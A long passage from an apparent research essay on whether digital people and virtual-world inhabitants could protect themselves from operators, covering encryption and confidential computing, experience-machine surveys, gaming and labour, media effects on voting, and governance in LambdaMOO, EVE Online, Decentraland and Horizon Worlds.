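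Working software is far behind. Bruce Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) describes simple calculations that would take several days. Since then Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has produced some of the few real measurements. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge Podcast, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could list all its answers. The team's roadmap for 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 bits of input, enough for eight letters of text, by the third quarter and listed the work as 10 per cent complete.

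In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that their method makes one stage of obfuscation at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. They still call obfuscation "far from practical" because a different stage now takes almost all the time. The method also depends on a new mathematical assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to try to break.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, is much more developed. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that uses one graphics processor to run an eight-billion-parameter language model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens. But most such systems need the user's help with every new token of text.

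Kanpak and Unat removed that requirement in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026). Their server chooses each token and feeds it back into the model while everything stays encrypted, and the user can be offline until the end. A digital person would need something similar, since a mind also builds each state on the one before. With GPT-2 small, a modest model from 2019, the prompt takes 4,630 seconds on one Nvidia H100, and each token then takes 544 seconds. Without encryption, the same chip can produce a token from a model of that size in a few thousandths of a second, so encryption slows it by a factor of very roughly 100,000. Christiano had guessed that the slowdown from homomorphic encryption would settle at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

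Even if homomorphic encryption were fast, someone or something would still have to hold the key that decrypts the results. In Christiano's scheme, the obfuscated controller holds it. Until obfuscation works, a digital person would have to leave the key with a friend or an institution outside the simulation and trust them not to use it.

Confidential computing is already in commercial use and runs at close to normal speed. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the data centre's software cannot read, and it signs a report showing a remote customer which program is running there. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one of these systems, lists what the customer must still trust, including the chip's manufacturer and the host, who must not physically attack the machine. A bank that rents servers can accept that condition, but for a digital person the host is the main danger.

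In 2025, researchers disclosed practical attacks of this kind, in which someone who can open the machine inserts a device between the processor and its memory and uses it to extract secrets. A proper fix would require changes inside the processor, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks that waiting for one is unrealistic. Sakurai's interim remedy is a certificate that links each chip to the organisation managing it, so that customers can check that their program is running in a guarded data centre rather than on a machine in an attacker's possession. The scheme depends on attackers being unable to reach the organisation's machines. A digital person could use it to learn which organisation's staff could open the server, but it would not protect them from those staff.

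The operator would also have physical possession of Christiano's counting device, and attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware. The device's advantage is that it is small and simple. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* calls for methods like this, which use a little secure hardware to protect a large computation. It also recommends openly published designs from several manufacturers, with independent inspection and shielding. These measures might defeat all but the most determined attackers.

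### Pausing and deletion

If every part of Christiano's scheme worked, the operator could not read a digital person's mind, edit it, rewind it or run an unauthorised copy. The operator could still turn the person off, because an encrypted program needs electricity like any other. In an appendix, Christiano lists "killing me prematurely" among the things that a malicious operator could do to an obfuscated person, and the counting device does not prevent it.

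The operator could also cut the person's connection to everyone else. The person would be safe at home, but would have to either live alone or pause themselves. Two friends in separate homes could agree on secret keys to recognise each other's messages, but they would still need somebody to deliver the messages.

The scheme would nevertheless give digital people back some leverage, because an operator could no longer break a strike by restoring last month's copies of the workers. That leverage helps only people whose work the operator still wants. Encryption does even less for people in tanks, because it can protect information but not their supply of food and oxygen.

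Inhabitants could try to solve this by owning the hardware. If a digital person's computer stood in a locked cellar with solar panels and batteries, no company could switch it off. Hanson's intuition about defending a volume of space would apply again, although the owner would need a robot or a trusted neighbour to defend it. Batteries could cover a power cut of a few days, but replacement chips would have to come from someone else.

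Distance could make a private cellar unattractive. Light takes about 0.67 milliseconds to travel 100 kilometres and back, which would feel like two thirds of a second to someone running a thousand times faster than a biological person. Conversations with a friend in the next city would be full of awkward pauses. Fast digital people would therefore have good reason to live close together in large data centres, which they could own only jointly. They would then need managers and outside workers, and would face the problem of the 20,000 again.

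*Re: The Colonization of Cypherspace*, another message from the extropians list, points out that a government could shut down a virtual world far more cheaply than it could destroy a stronghold in space. Inhabitants who owned the servers would still face this danger, because they would depend on the same government to enforce their property rights.

Keeping copies with several hosts would make it harder for any one company or government to kill somebody. But these backups, which Jenkins relied on, conflict with Christiano's protection against rewinding. A controller that blocks old states from running would also block last week's backup after a fire. The person could recover only by receiving exactly the same inputs again, up to the fire, so somebody would need to have kept them all.

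Several hosts could share the decision instead. Imagine that five of them each keep an encrypted copy, and that a fixed number must agree before any copy can run. Suppose also that each host has a 10 per cent chance of turning hostile, independently of the others. The hosts can misuse the person if enough of them are hostile to give permission, and can stop the person if too few friendly ones remain to give it:

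| Hosts that must agree | Chance that hostile hosts could misuse the person | Chance that they could stop the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Someone who feared torture more than death would choose a higher number than someone who feared death more. Requiring three out of five hosts reduces both risks to less than a tenth of their level with a single host. The 10 per cent figure is invented, however, and the hosts might not be independent. Hosts in one country could all receive the same court order, and hosts that used the same processor could all have the same flaw.

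*Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a related arrangement for Ethereum, where many independent computers called validators already keep shared programs running. Obfuscation would hide private data from the validators. Several parties could create the obfuscated program together, and it would stay secure as long as at least one of them was honest. The proposal concerns financial and other contracts rather than minds, and depends on obfuscation that nobody can yet run at a useful size.

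Validators do their work because the network pays them, and a digital person's hosts would presumably expect payment too. Someone with no earnings could set up a fund before uploading and have it pay five hosts in five countries. The fund would last only as long as its trustees were honest and the courts still treated the upload as a person who could own it.

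## Whether people would move into virtual worlds and stop taking part in politics

All of these designs depend on a population willing to live in simulations, and none exists yet. Both worries also depend on the inhabitants no longer following politics outside. Either could happen without the other, since people might spend their lives in simulations and still vote on the electricity supply, and many people who have never owned a headset don't vote.

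### Surveys about the experience machine

Nozick expected most readers to refuse to enter his experience machine, and philosophers debated what the refusal meant for decades before anyone measured how common it was. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused had ignored a condition of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might malfunction. Nozick's version rules out malfunctions, but anyone deciding whether to entrust their body to a real operator ought to worry about them.

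In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked whether people would leave a simulated life, rather than whether they would enter one. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your brain has been plugged into a machine all along, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to groups of 24 students. When they were told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose to return to it. When they were told they were really in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent did, and when they were told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. In another version, students learned only that life outside was nothing like the one they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

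These groups are so small that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and the true figure for Monaco could easily be anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. But the contrast with Nozick's version is too large to be due to chance. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, most should have wanted to leave it, particularly for Monaco.

De Brigard attributes the contrast to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, which would explain both refusing to enter the machine and refusing to leave it. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives examples from other research. In one, experimenters rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10 per cent swapped when given the chance. In another, two groups of electricity customers with different service chose among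 six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60 per cent picked the one the researchers had labelled as their current service, and 6 per cent picked the other group's current service. People also tend to count a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

To weaken the bias, Weijers asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine, and he must now choose between them permanently. Of 77 students, 42 (about 55 per cent) recommended the machine.

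That is about 40 percentage points above Nozick's version, but status quo bias accounts for only part of the rise. Weijers (2018) breaks down the increase in a later set of conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing irrelevant details from the story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and saying the stranger had already spent half their life in the machine added the last 12. Deciding for a stranger may also reduce attachment to one's present life, so status quo bias could explain between 12 and 24 of the 40 points.

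Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's machine was also far more fun. Someone can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure, as most of De Brigard's students did when their real life was in a prison. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom chose real life. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, which critics regard as a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 gave a reason that fitted that answer.

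| Survey | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's 1974 version | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Leave for an unspecified real life | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Leave for prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Leave for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Advise Boris, who was happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, who would be equally happy | 81 | 10% |

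Reality therefore seems to matter to most people, but as one of several things they value. How the pleasure is produced also matters. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would accept a machine like Nozick's, while 53 per cent would take a pill with similar benefits. A pill leaves its user in the ordinary world among the same people, as does a headset worn for only part of the day.

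In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Guido Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the thought experiment. Some people who refuse to enter the machine themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

### If friends and family went first

Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, credits Basil Smith with suggesting another explanation of De Brigard's results, that people are rationally keeping relationships and places they value. Anyone who left the machine in De Brigard's scenario would lose every friend they had. If attachment to friends explains the results, people would follow their friends into simulations, whereas a bias would keep them where they are.

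In a test of this reported in the 2018 slides, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would serve them alone, with simulated and improved versions of the people they liked. Told to consider only what was best for themselves, 42 per cent said they should. In a second version, given to another 101 people, their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and would never be in contact again. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent, even though going in would not reunite anybody.

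A rough calculation suggests that about 57 per cent of people would eventually move into virtual worlds. This assumes that people do what they told Weijers, that everyone's circle is typical of the population, and that willingness rises in a straight line from 42 per cent when no friends have gone to 68 per cent when all have. If *x* is the share already inside, the share willing to be there is 0.42 + 0.26*x*. The first wave takes in 42 per cent, and their departure raises the willing share to 53 per cent. It then rises more slowly until it levels off at 0.42/(1 − 0.26), or about 57 per cent. On these assumptions, 43 per cent of people would never go in, and attachment to friends would increase the number who do by about a third.

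People's real choices could differ from their survey answers in either direction. Weijers told people to ignore the effect on dependants, which parents of small children could not do in real life. In earlier surveys, people gave such responsibilities as a reason to refuse, although the instructions had ruled them out. But people would have to enter Weijers's machine alone and could never leave. Chalmers's reality machine would let friends go in together and leave when they liked, which removes two of the main reasons for refusing. Weijers also found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or had felt depressed in the past week, were more willing to enter. He warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

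People are also unlikely to face Nozick's choice all at once. A person might spend two hours a day in virtual worlds at twenty, six at thirty and most of the day at fifty, without ever deciding to move in. Status quo bias makes a sudden exodus unlikely and would slow each of these increases, but each new level of use would become the status quo. By fifty, the bias would favor staying in virtual worlds, as it would from the start for children who grew up there, so a gradual move would be hard to reverse.

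### Castronova's exodus and the technology of 2026

Edward Castronova, an American economist who studied trade inside online games, made the best-known forecast that people would move into virtual worlds. In *Exodus to the Virtual World* (2007), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would become immersed in them within a generation or two, and that society outside would change because those people would no longer be doing what they used to do there. Online role-playing games had about 30 million players when the book appeared, according to "Exodus to the Virtual World / Digital Culture, Play, and Identity", a review in the art magazine *Frieze*. The players' average age was 33 and rising by a year every year, which suggested that people were not growing out of the games.

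Castronova thought people who moved into virtual worlds would still compare the outside world with their games and find it badly designed. Players who had enjoyed choosing their own teams, for instance, might expect to do the same at work. He also wanted governments to use virtual worlds to test policies. If he was right about players' expectations, an exodus could produce more political demands, at least from people who still had jobs outside.

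Nearly twenty years later, his numbers look reasonable for virtual worlds on flat screens but far too high for immersive virtual reality. Roblox, a platform on which users build and visit one another's games, passed 100 million daily users in 2025. Most reach it by phone, tablet or computer, and many are children whose playing time is limited by school. Headsets remain uncommon even among enthusiasts. Valve runs the largest shop for computer games, and its monthly surveys of customers' equipment in 2024 and 2025 found that only around 2 per cent had a headset connected.

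Meta's spending suggests that demand for virtual worlds has stayed low despite years of heavy subsidy. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, reported operating losses of about $16 billion in 2023, $18 billion in 2024 and $19 billion in 2025. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff and moved investment from virtual worlds towards glasses, which add images to the physical world instead of replacing it. The company, which had renamed itself after the metaverse in 2021, was by then betting that people would rather stay in the physical world, though it may be wrong.

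Genie 3, an AI model that Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a line of text into a scene that a user can walk through, rendered at 24 frames per second. At its release a scene stayed consistent for only a few minutes, but later models will probably extend that quickly. Until now, building a rich virtual world has taken a large studio, which needs many customers in the same world. If a model can build one on request, each person could have a private world full of agreeable characters, which is close to the machine that 42 per cent of Weijers's respondents said they should accept. The user would be the only real person in that world, and so would have nobody there with whom to discuss public matters such as the power supply.

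In Blaze Media's *Simps for simulation see reality as a problem to be solved*, the engineer Stephen Pimentel fears that people who prefer generated worlds may lose the ability to endure the truth. Alistair Alexander, in the Blog of the APA's *Of AI, Unreality and Our Planetary Reality*, compares online life to a Las Vegas casino, where the lack of windows and clocks keeps people from thinking about the outside world. Both are essays rather than research. Alexander states that the average human spends over six and a half hours a day watching a screen, about 40 per cent of waking time, but he names no source, and the figure can hardly hold for everyone when more than 2 billion people are not online. Much of the time that people who are online spend on screens is work, and some of it is reading the news.

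### Young men and video games

The most careful evidence of how people respond to better entertainment, rather than what they say in surveys about imaginary machines, concerns American men aged 21 to 30. Their working hours fell in the early twenty-first century while they played more video games. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how much of the fall in working hours was caused by the increase in gaming.

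Someone who loses a job has more time to play, so the four economists had to estimate how much extra gaming to expect from free time alone. They used time diaries from the American Time Use Survey and compared states and industries where the labour market had worsened to different degrees. Among young men, 1 per cent more leisure went with about 2.5 per cent more recreational computing, which includes gaming. They call such an activity a "leisure luxury" because it takes up a larger share of free time as free time grows.

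Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, young men's recreational computing rose by 60 per cent, or 2.7 hours a week. Their extra free time alone would have raised it by 22 per cent. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the remaining 38 percentage points to better games and computers, and estimate that these improvements reduced young men's working hours by 2.2 per cent. That is nearly half of the fall in working hours that young men recorded in their diaries, and nearly three quarters of the difference between that fall and the smaller one among older men. In a 2017 working paper, they had estimated a reduction of between 1.5 and 3 per cent.

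A little over a third of the extra gaming (22 points) followed from having more free time, and the rest (38 points) came from better games drawing people in. This split is relevant to whether retreat or loss of influence comes first, and it suggests that both routes operated at once, though on a small scale. A reduction of 2.2 per cent is about 50 minutes a week. Aguiar and colleagues note in an appendix that even in the later period only 30 per cent of young men recorded any recreational computing in their diaries, up from 23 per cent.

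The "nearly half" figure also depends on which measure of the decline is used. In the larger Current Population Survey, young men's yearly hours fell by 10.9 per cent between 2000 and 2017, and the 2.2 per cent attributed to better games is a fifth of that. The periods differ, so the smaller share doesn't correct the larger one, but it is a reason not to quote the larger one alone. The economists also say that better games explain very little of the decline during the Great Recession, when employers were cutting jobs.

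Critics doubt even the smaller effect. Dean Baker, an American economist, notes that employment fell more sharply among less-educated women, a decline nobody attributes to games. This shows that something else was reducing employment, as the study acknowledges, but it doesn't settle whether games reduced it further among men. The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* looks at young men without jobs. They played 2.5 hours more a week than similar men a decade earlier, but they also spent 4.7 hours more on education and looking for work, and their total leisure fell by 4.8 hours. Games had replaced other entertainment, and these men did not seem to have withdrawn from the outside world.

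Another weakness of the method is that it counts any general increase in the appeal of gaming as better technology. If gaming became more socially acceptable for 25-year-old men, the model would count that as an improvement in the games. This matters less for the question of an exodus than for economics, because a change in social attitudes could draw people into virtual worlds as effectively as a better headset.

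People who spend all their time in virtual worlds also need someone to support them. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that 46 per cent of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative in 2000, and 67 per cent in 2015. Parents can support one son who plays all day, but a whole generation living in virtual worlds would need income from capital or the state. The data also could not show whether games form habits, which Aguiar and colleagues call an extremely interesting question. If they do, their effect could be much larger over forty years than over ten.

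### Television, broadband and the vote

People who work less don't necessarily withdraw from politics, and some might use the spare time to campaign. Economists have tested a claim similar to Nathan Robinson's about political "deactivation" by studying earlier media that reached some places before others for reasons unrelated to politics.

*Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), by Matthew Gentzkow, estimates how television affected turnout in the United States. Some cities got television years before others because of the Second World War and then a freeze on new broadcasting licences from 1948 to 1952. Gentzkow compared changes in turnout as television arrived. In midterm congressional elections, each decade of television lowered turnout by about 2 percentage points, enough to explain half of the fall since the 1950s. In presidential years the effect was smaller and less certain, and would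 explain about a quarter of the fall.

His explanation is that television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more politics, so they came to know less about it. Turnout fell most in the mid-term congressional races because newspapers covered them closely and early television hardly did. If this is right, entertainment does harm more by displacing news than by being absorbing. A virtual world might avoid much of that harm if its inhabitants came across reports from the power stations, and one without such reports could do harm even if people spent little time in it.

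Broadband had a similar but weaker effect in Germany. In *E-lections* (2014), Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich compared places just within about 4.2 kilometres of a telephone exchange with places just beyond. Early broadband ran over copper wires and worked badly past that distance, and engineers had placed the exchanges decades earlier with only telephone calls in mind. Broadband slightly reduced turnout, and no party consistently gained. The researchers link the difference they found between national and local elections to newspapers, since the internet displaced national papers but not local ones.

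*Politics 2.0* (2018), by Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio, also used the old telephone network to compare Italian municipalities. Between 1996 and 2008, broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections. But places with broadband also had more local protest groups, which organised online, and higher turnout in referendums that the main parties mostly opposed. In 2013 those groups stood for parliament as the Five Star Movement and won about a quarter of the vote, and broadband's negative effect on turnout essentially disappeared.

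Many Italians who had withdrawn from politics were dissatisfied with the existing parties, and they returned when a new one suited them. A study that ended in 2008 would have missed this and concluded that the internet was drawing them away from politics. Their return gives some support to Duvenaud's expectation that people with spare time would become more active. But it took more than a decade, and the state had kept polling stations open in the meantime. If inhabitants of virtual worlds lost interest in politics for fifteen years, their parliament might abolish the inspection office before they returned.

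Entertainment can also change how people vote. Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy before others in the early 1980s. It showed films, cartoons, sport and game shows, and at first had no news. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, compares places that received it early with places that received it late. When Berlusconi first stood for office in 1994, his party did roughly one percentage point better in the places with early reception, and the advantage lasted through five elections. It was strongest among the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the old. People who had watched as children were less civic-minded as adults and did worse in tests of cognitive skill, and Durante, Pinotti and Tesei believe this made them more receptive to his populist language.

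A difference of one point seldom decides an election. It is more striking that the effect was still there almost twenty years later, when Mediaset's channels had only a few years' head start. Berlusconi also owned the channels. It seems that a programme can help its owner without containing any propaganda, and the operator of a virtual world would control much more of a child's experience than the cartoons they watch.

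### How much voting would have to fall

None of these effects comes close to removing a population's electoral power. Suppose a share *s* of citizens live inside virtual worlds and vote at rate *a*, while the rest vote at rate *b*. Even if everyone outside voted as a bloc against them, those inside would be outvoted only if *sa* were less than (1 − *s*)*b*. If 90 per cent of citizens live inside and 70 per cent of the outsiders vote, turnout inside would have to fall below about 8 per cent. If it started at 60 per cent and fell by 2 percentage points a decade, that would take about 260 years.

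Turnout has been that low among people who physically left their country. The Federal Voting Assistance Program, a US government office, estimated that about 8 per cent of adult Americans living abroad voted in 2020, compared with about two thirds of eligible Americans overall. Some had trouble getting a ballot in time, and many no longer cared much about the result. Inhabitants would have more at stake than emigrants do, and if they remembered that, they might vote more like television viewers than like emigrants.

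High turnout would not help much if voters lost track of politics, as the television viewers Gentzkow studied did. A parliament elected by 60 per cent of inhabitants could still hand over control of the hardware that runs the simulation without any voters having opposed it.

The television and broadband studies also leave out most of what a move into simulations would change. The viewers spent only a few hours a day on entertainment, kept their jobs, voted in the town where they watched, and still used the roads and hospitals that their votes affected. The studies therefore provide some evidence about people who use headsets but otherwise live ordinary lives, weaker evidence about people in tanks, and no evidence about digital people, who might not have a vote at all.

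To settle the question, researchers would have to follow heavy users of immersive worlds for many years, starting before they first entered. Comparing users with non-users at one moment would not be enough, because people who feel depressed or have lost their jobs may be more likely to enter and also less likely to vote. Researchers could offer free equipment and access by lottery, or study a service that reached some towns before others, as Gentzkow did. To detect a fall in turnout from 60 to 58 per cent by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 9,500 people in each group, but fewer than 400 in each would be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

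Turnout in general elections would be the easiest measure to record and perhaps the least informative. It would be more useful to find out whether long-term users could name the company that ran their servers, noticed when a utility's performance got worse, and would complain to anyone. Researchers would also need to separate worlds that carried outside news from those that did not, since Gentzkow's explanation implies a large difference between them. The Italian reversal means a trial should run for at least fifteen years. At the end, researchers should withdraw the equipment from some users to see whether they took up politics again or looked for another way into a virtual world.

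## What existing virtual worlds show about the power of operators

Inhabitants who did keep up with politics would still need some way to make operators obey them. Users of virtual worlds have looked for one since the early 1990s, when those worlds were entirely text. They have voted, protested, cancelled subscriptions and gone to court. They had much less to lose than people in tanks would, but their experience is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether inhabitants can constrain the people who run the servers.

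### Self-government in LambdaMOO

Pavel Curtis, a programmer at the research laboratory Xerox PARC in California, opened LambdaMOO in October 1990 and ran it on his own workstation. It belonged to a family of text worlds described in his paper *Mudding*. Players typed commands, read descriptions of what happened, and could build and program new rooms and objects. People who connected read that they were entering "a new kind of society", according to *1990 LambdaMOO*, a history of the game.

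Curtis and a few other administrators, called wizards, could alter or remove anything in that society. At first they also settled its quarrels. A history on Stanford University's website describes how the work became more than they could handle. They put troublesome users on red, grey and black lists, added commands for suspending people, and for a time limited how many could connect at once, but the population kept growing. In December 1992 Curtis announced that the wizards would no longer intervene in "social" matters. They would maintain the software, and the players would have to run their own society.

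Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993) describes how a player called Mr. Bungle used a program to make other people's characters appear to perform violent sexual acts in a crowded room of a virtual world. Another player temporarily stopped him with a virtual gun that caged its target. Many people wanted the character permanently deleted, which only a wizard, or administrator, could do. The players had no procedure for deciding the matter, and they held a long meeting without reaching a decision. A wizard who had attended then deleted Mr. Bungle on his own authority, but the person behind the character soon came back under another name.

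Curtis responded by creating a system of petitions and ballots, and the wizards promised to carry out the results. Stanford University's *lambda moo* and *The Government of LambdaMoo* describe the process. A player could petition for any technical action that would serve a social goal. After ten people had signed, a wizard checked that the change was feasible, would not endanger the running of LambdaMOO and was unlikely to break real-world laws. The petition then needed support equal to 5 per cent of the average vote on all ballots, or 30 supporters if that average was 600. A two-week vote followed, and the proposal passed if at least twice as many people voted for it as against it, so 201 voters out of 600 could block it.

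The players used this system to set up arbitration, in which volunteer players judged disputes. According to Stanford University's account of these years, a case involving a player called SamIAm caused an uproar, and critics attacked both the handling of the case and arbitration itself. In 1995 Curtis and others tried to pass a bill of rights and a constitution. Both failed, partly because few players were interested in politics and partly because nobody could tell which freedoms the drafts would restrict.

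On 16 May 1996 the wizards took their authority back. They announced that they no longer believed they could limit themselves to technical decisions, and that they would stop avoiding actions with social implications. In three and a half years, they wrote, nobody had found a way to stop disruptive players from creating "an intolerably hostile working environment for the wizards".

### Why the wizards could not stay out of politics

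Nearly every political decision in LambdaMOO was carried out with a command that only a wizard (an administrator) could run. Once users had asked the wizards to delete Mr. Bungle, the wizards could not stay neutral, because deleting him would punish him and refusing would leave him free to attack someone else.

The wizards still had discretion under the ballot system. Voters approved proposals in ordinary English, and a wizard had to turn them into code that covered every case, including those the voters had not thought about. The wizards also had to decide whether a popular proposal would endanger the system, and the players could not easily check their judgment because the wizards understood the system best.

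*LambdaMOO takes a new direction*, an academic's comment on the 1992 announcement, concludes that it is completely impossible to separate the technology of a social system from its rules. Even if that is true, whoever runs the technology need not govern. A city council can keep authority over its water engineers because it pays them and can dismiss and replace them. LambdaMOO's players had no such hold over the wizards, so the ballots were binding only as long as the wizards chose to be bound by them.

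The wizards also had good reason to complain, since they did a thankless job for people who blamed them for the results. They took part in the society they maintained, as Rodley wants outside workers to do. This gave them a reason to care about it, but also made them easy for angry players to find. A virtual society that wanted to keep its outside workers under control would also have to protect them from abuse.

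Players who disliked the wizards' return could leave fairly easily. Curtis had given away the server software, so anyone with a suitable computer could start another world, and many people did. Some groups of friends have kept theirs running for decades. People who left LambdaMOO lost what they had built there and the company of some other players, but they could build again under their own rules.

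### An advisory council and a vote for token holders

The Icelandic company CCP Games launched the space game EVE Online in 2003. In 2008, after players had caught an employee giving valuable blueprints to his own side in the game, CCP set up an elected player council called the Council of Stellar Management. Council members sign confidentiality agreements, see some of the company's plans early and travel to Iceland to argue about them. They can't order CCP to do anything, and only CCP can change the game.

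About 11 per cent of eligible accounts voted in the first election, and about 17 per cent in 2012. Each eligible account has one vote, so an enthusiast with five accounts has five votes. The large player alliances tell their members whom to support. In 2012 the leader of one alliance won about 10,000 of the 59,000 votes.

EVE's players had the most influence when they threatened to leave. In the summer of 2011 CCP began selling virtual clothing, including a monocle for about $60, and somebody leaked a company newsletter that discussed selling much more than clothes. Crowds of players fired on a monument at the game's main trading hub, and many cancelled their subscriptions. The cancellations gave CCP a reason to negotiate, and it flew the council to Iceland for emergency talks, where it gave assurances that it would not sell advantages in combat. That autumn its chief executive apologised,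 and the company went back to working on spaceships.

Decentraland, which opened to the public in 2020, went furthest in giving formal power to its users. Its land is divided into plots, which people own as tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. People who hold land or the world's currency, MANA, vote on matters such as grants, offensive names and who may run the content servers. Each MANA counts as one vote and each plot as 2,000. Under the original rules, a major governance proposal needed at least 6 million votes in favour. One investor with 6 million MANA could supply all of those votes, as many as 3,000 people with one plot each.

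Many proposals in Decentraland have drawn only one or two hundred voters, although hundreds of thousands of accounts hold its currency, MANA, so turnout has often been well under 1 per cent. Votes also depend on ownership, so somebody who spends every evening there but owns nothing has no vote, while an investor who has never visited may have millions. If people lived in such a world full time, outsiders could buy control of it without breaking any rule.

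Successful votes in Decentraland did not take effect automatically, either. When the system began, a committee of three people held the digital keys needed to enact many decisions, and a separate security board could block them. Users still have some protection that EVE's players lack, because several independent operators run the content servers and the code is public, so no single company could easily close the whole world. Decentraland has come closest so far to Chalmers's hope that nobody would own the metaverse, but control is spread among several operators rather than among the inhabitants.

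### What users keep when a world closes

An operator has the most power over users when it closes a world. In January 2023, Microsoft announced that it would close AltspaceVR, the social world where Chalmers had given his interview about corporate gods. Users had seven weeks to say goodbye and download what they had made, but they could not keep the world itself or the software that ran it.

On 17 March 2026 Meta told users of Horizon Worlds that they would lose access through Quest headsets on 15 June and could continue only on phones and the web. *Updates to Your Meta Quest Experience in 2026* (MisterOsiris, 2026), a post by a Meta community manager, gave the timetable. Four worlds would disappear from virtual reality by the end of March, the last bonuses for people who built VR worlds would come in May, and nobody could publish or update a VR world after 15 June. The post mentioned no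 way to export a VR world or run it on another server, and Meta had turned off replies. On Meta's feedback site, users asked the company to preserve worlds that had taken years of creative work and gave some of them emotional support.

Meta's decision to shut down Horizon Worlds in VR lasted barely a day, according to Euronews' *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that the company would keep existing worlds available in VR to support fans who had contacted it. UploadVR's *Meta Backtracks, Will Keep Horizon Worlds VR Support "For Existing Games"* reports that this applied only to worlds that ran on Meta's older software, "for the foreseeable future", while new development would go to phones. By November, according to Luna's *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (2026),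 Meta had also removed the feed of worlds from its main phone app for some users and was transferring most of the worlds to a new app, Horizon Create.

The notice periods in four well-known cases were similar, but what users could do afterwards varied:

| World | Notice | What users kept | Could they run it themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Heroes (2012) | 91 days | Nothing playable | Unofficially at first, then under a licence from 2024 |
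| AltspaceVR (2023) | 49 days | Content they had downloaded | No |
| The Crew (2024) | 108 days | Nothing playable | Only after fans wrote replacement server software |
| Horizon Worlds in VR (2026) | 90 days, before the partial reversal | Existing worlds on the older software | No |

City of Heroes, an online superhero game, had the best outcome. A few fans ran a secret copy for years after its publisher, NCSoft, shut it down. Other players found out in 2019, public servers appeared, and in 2024 NCSoft licensed one of them. The fans succeeded because somebody had obtained the server code and NCSoft chose not to stop them. People living in a simulation could not rely on either, and those whose bodies were kept in tanks could not realistically wait twelve years for a licence.

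Three months would be short notice for someone who had lived in a virtual world for decades and had to find another host or a home outside it.

### The campaign to keep games playable

Stop Killing Games, a campaign that the video maker Ross Scott began in 2024, tries to give users a legal claim on games that publishers abandon. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) relates that the campaign followed Ubisoft's closure of The Crew, a racing game. Even the game's single-player mode had depended on Ubisoft's servers, so people who had paid for it could no longer play at all.

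The campaign's supporters launched a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it gets at least a million signatures and reaches a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. The European Commission (2026) counted over 1.29 million valid signatures and found that the initiative had reached the minimum in 24 states. The organisers wanted publishers to leave games playable when they ended support. They did not ask for ownership of the games or expect publishers to keep paying for servers, and they said the rule should apply only to games not yet developed.

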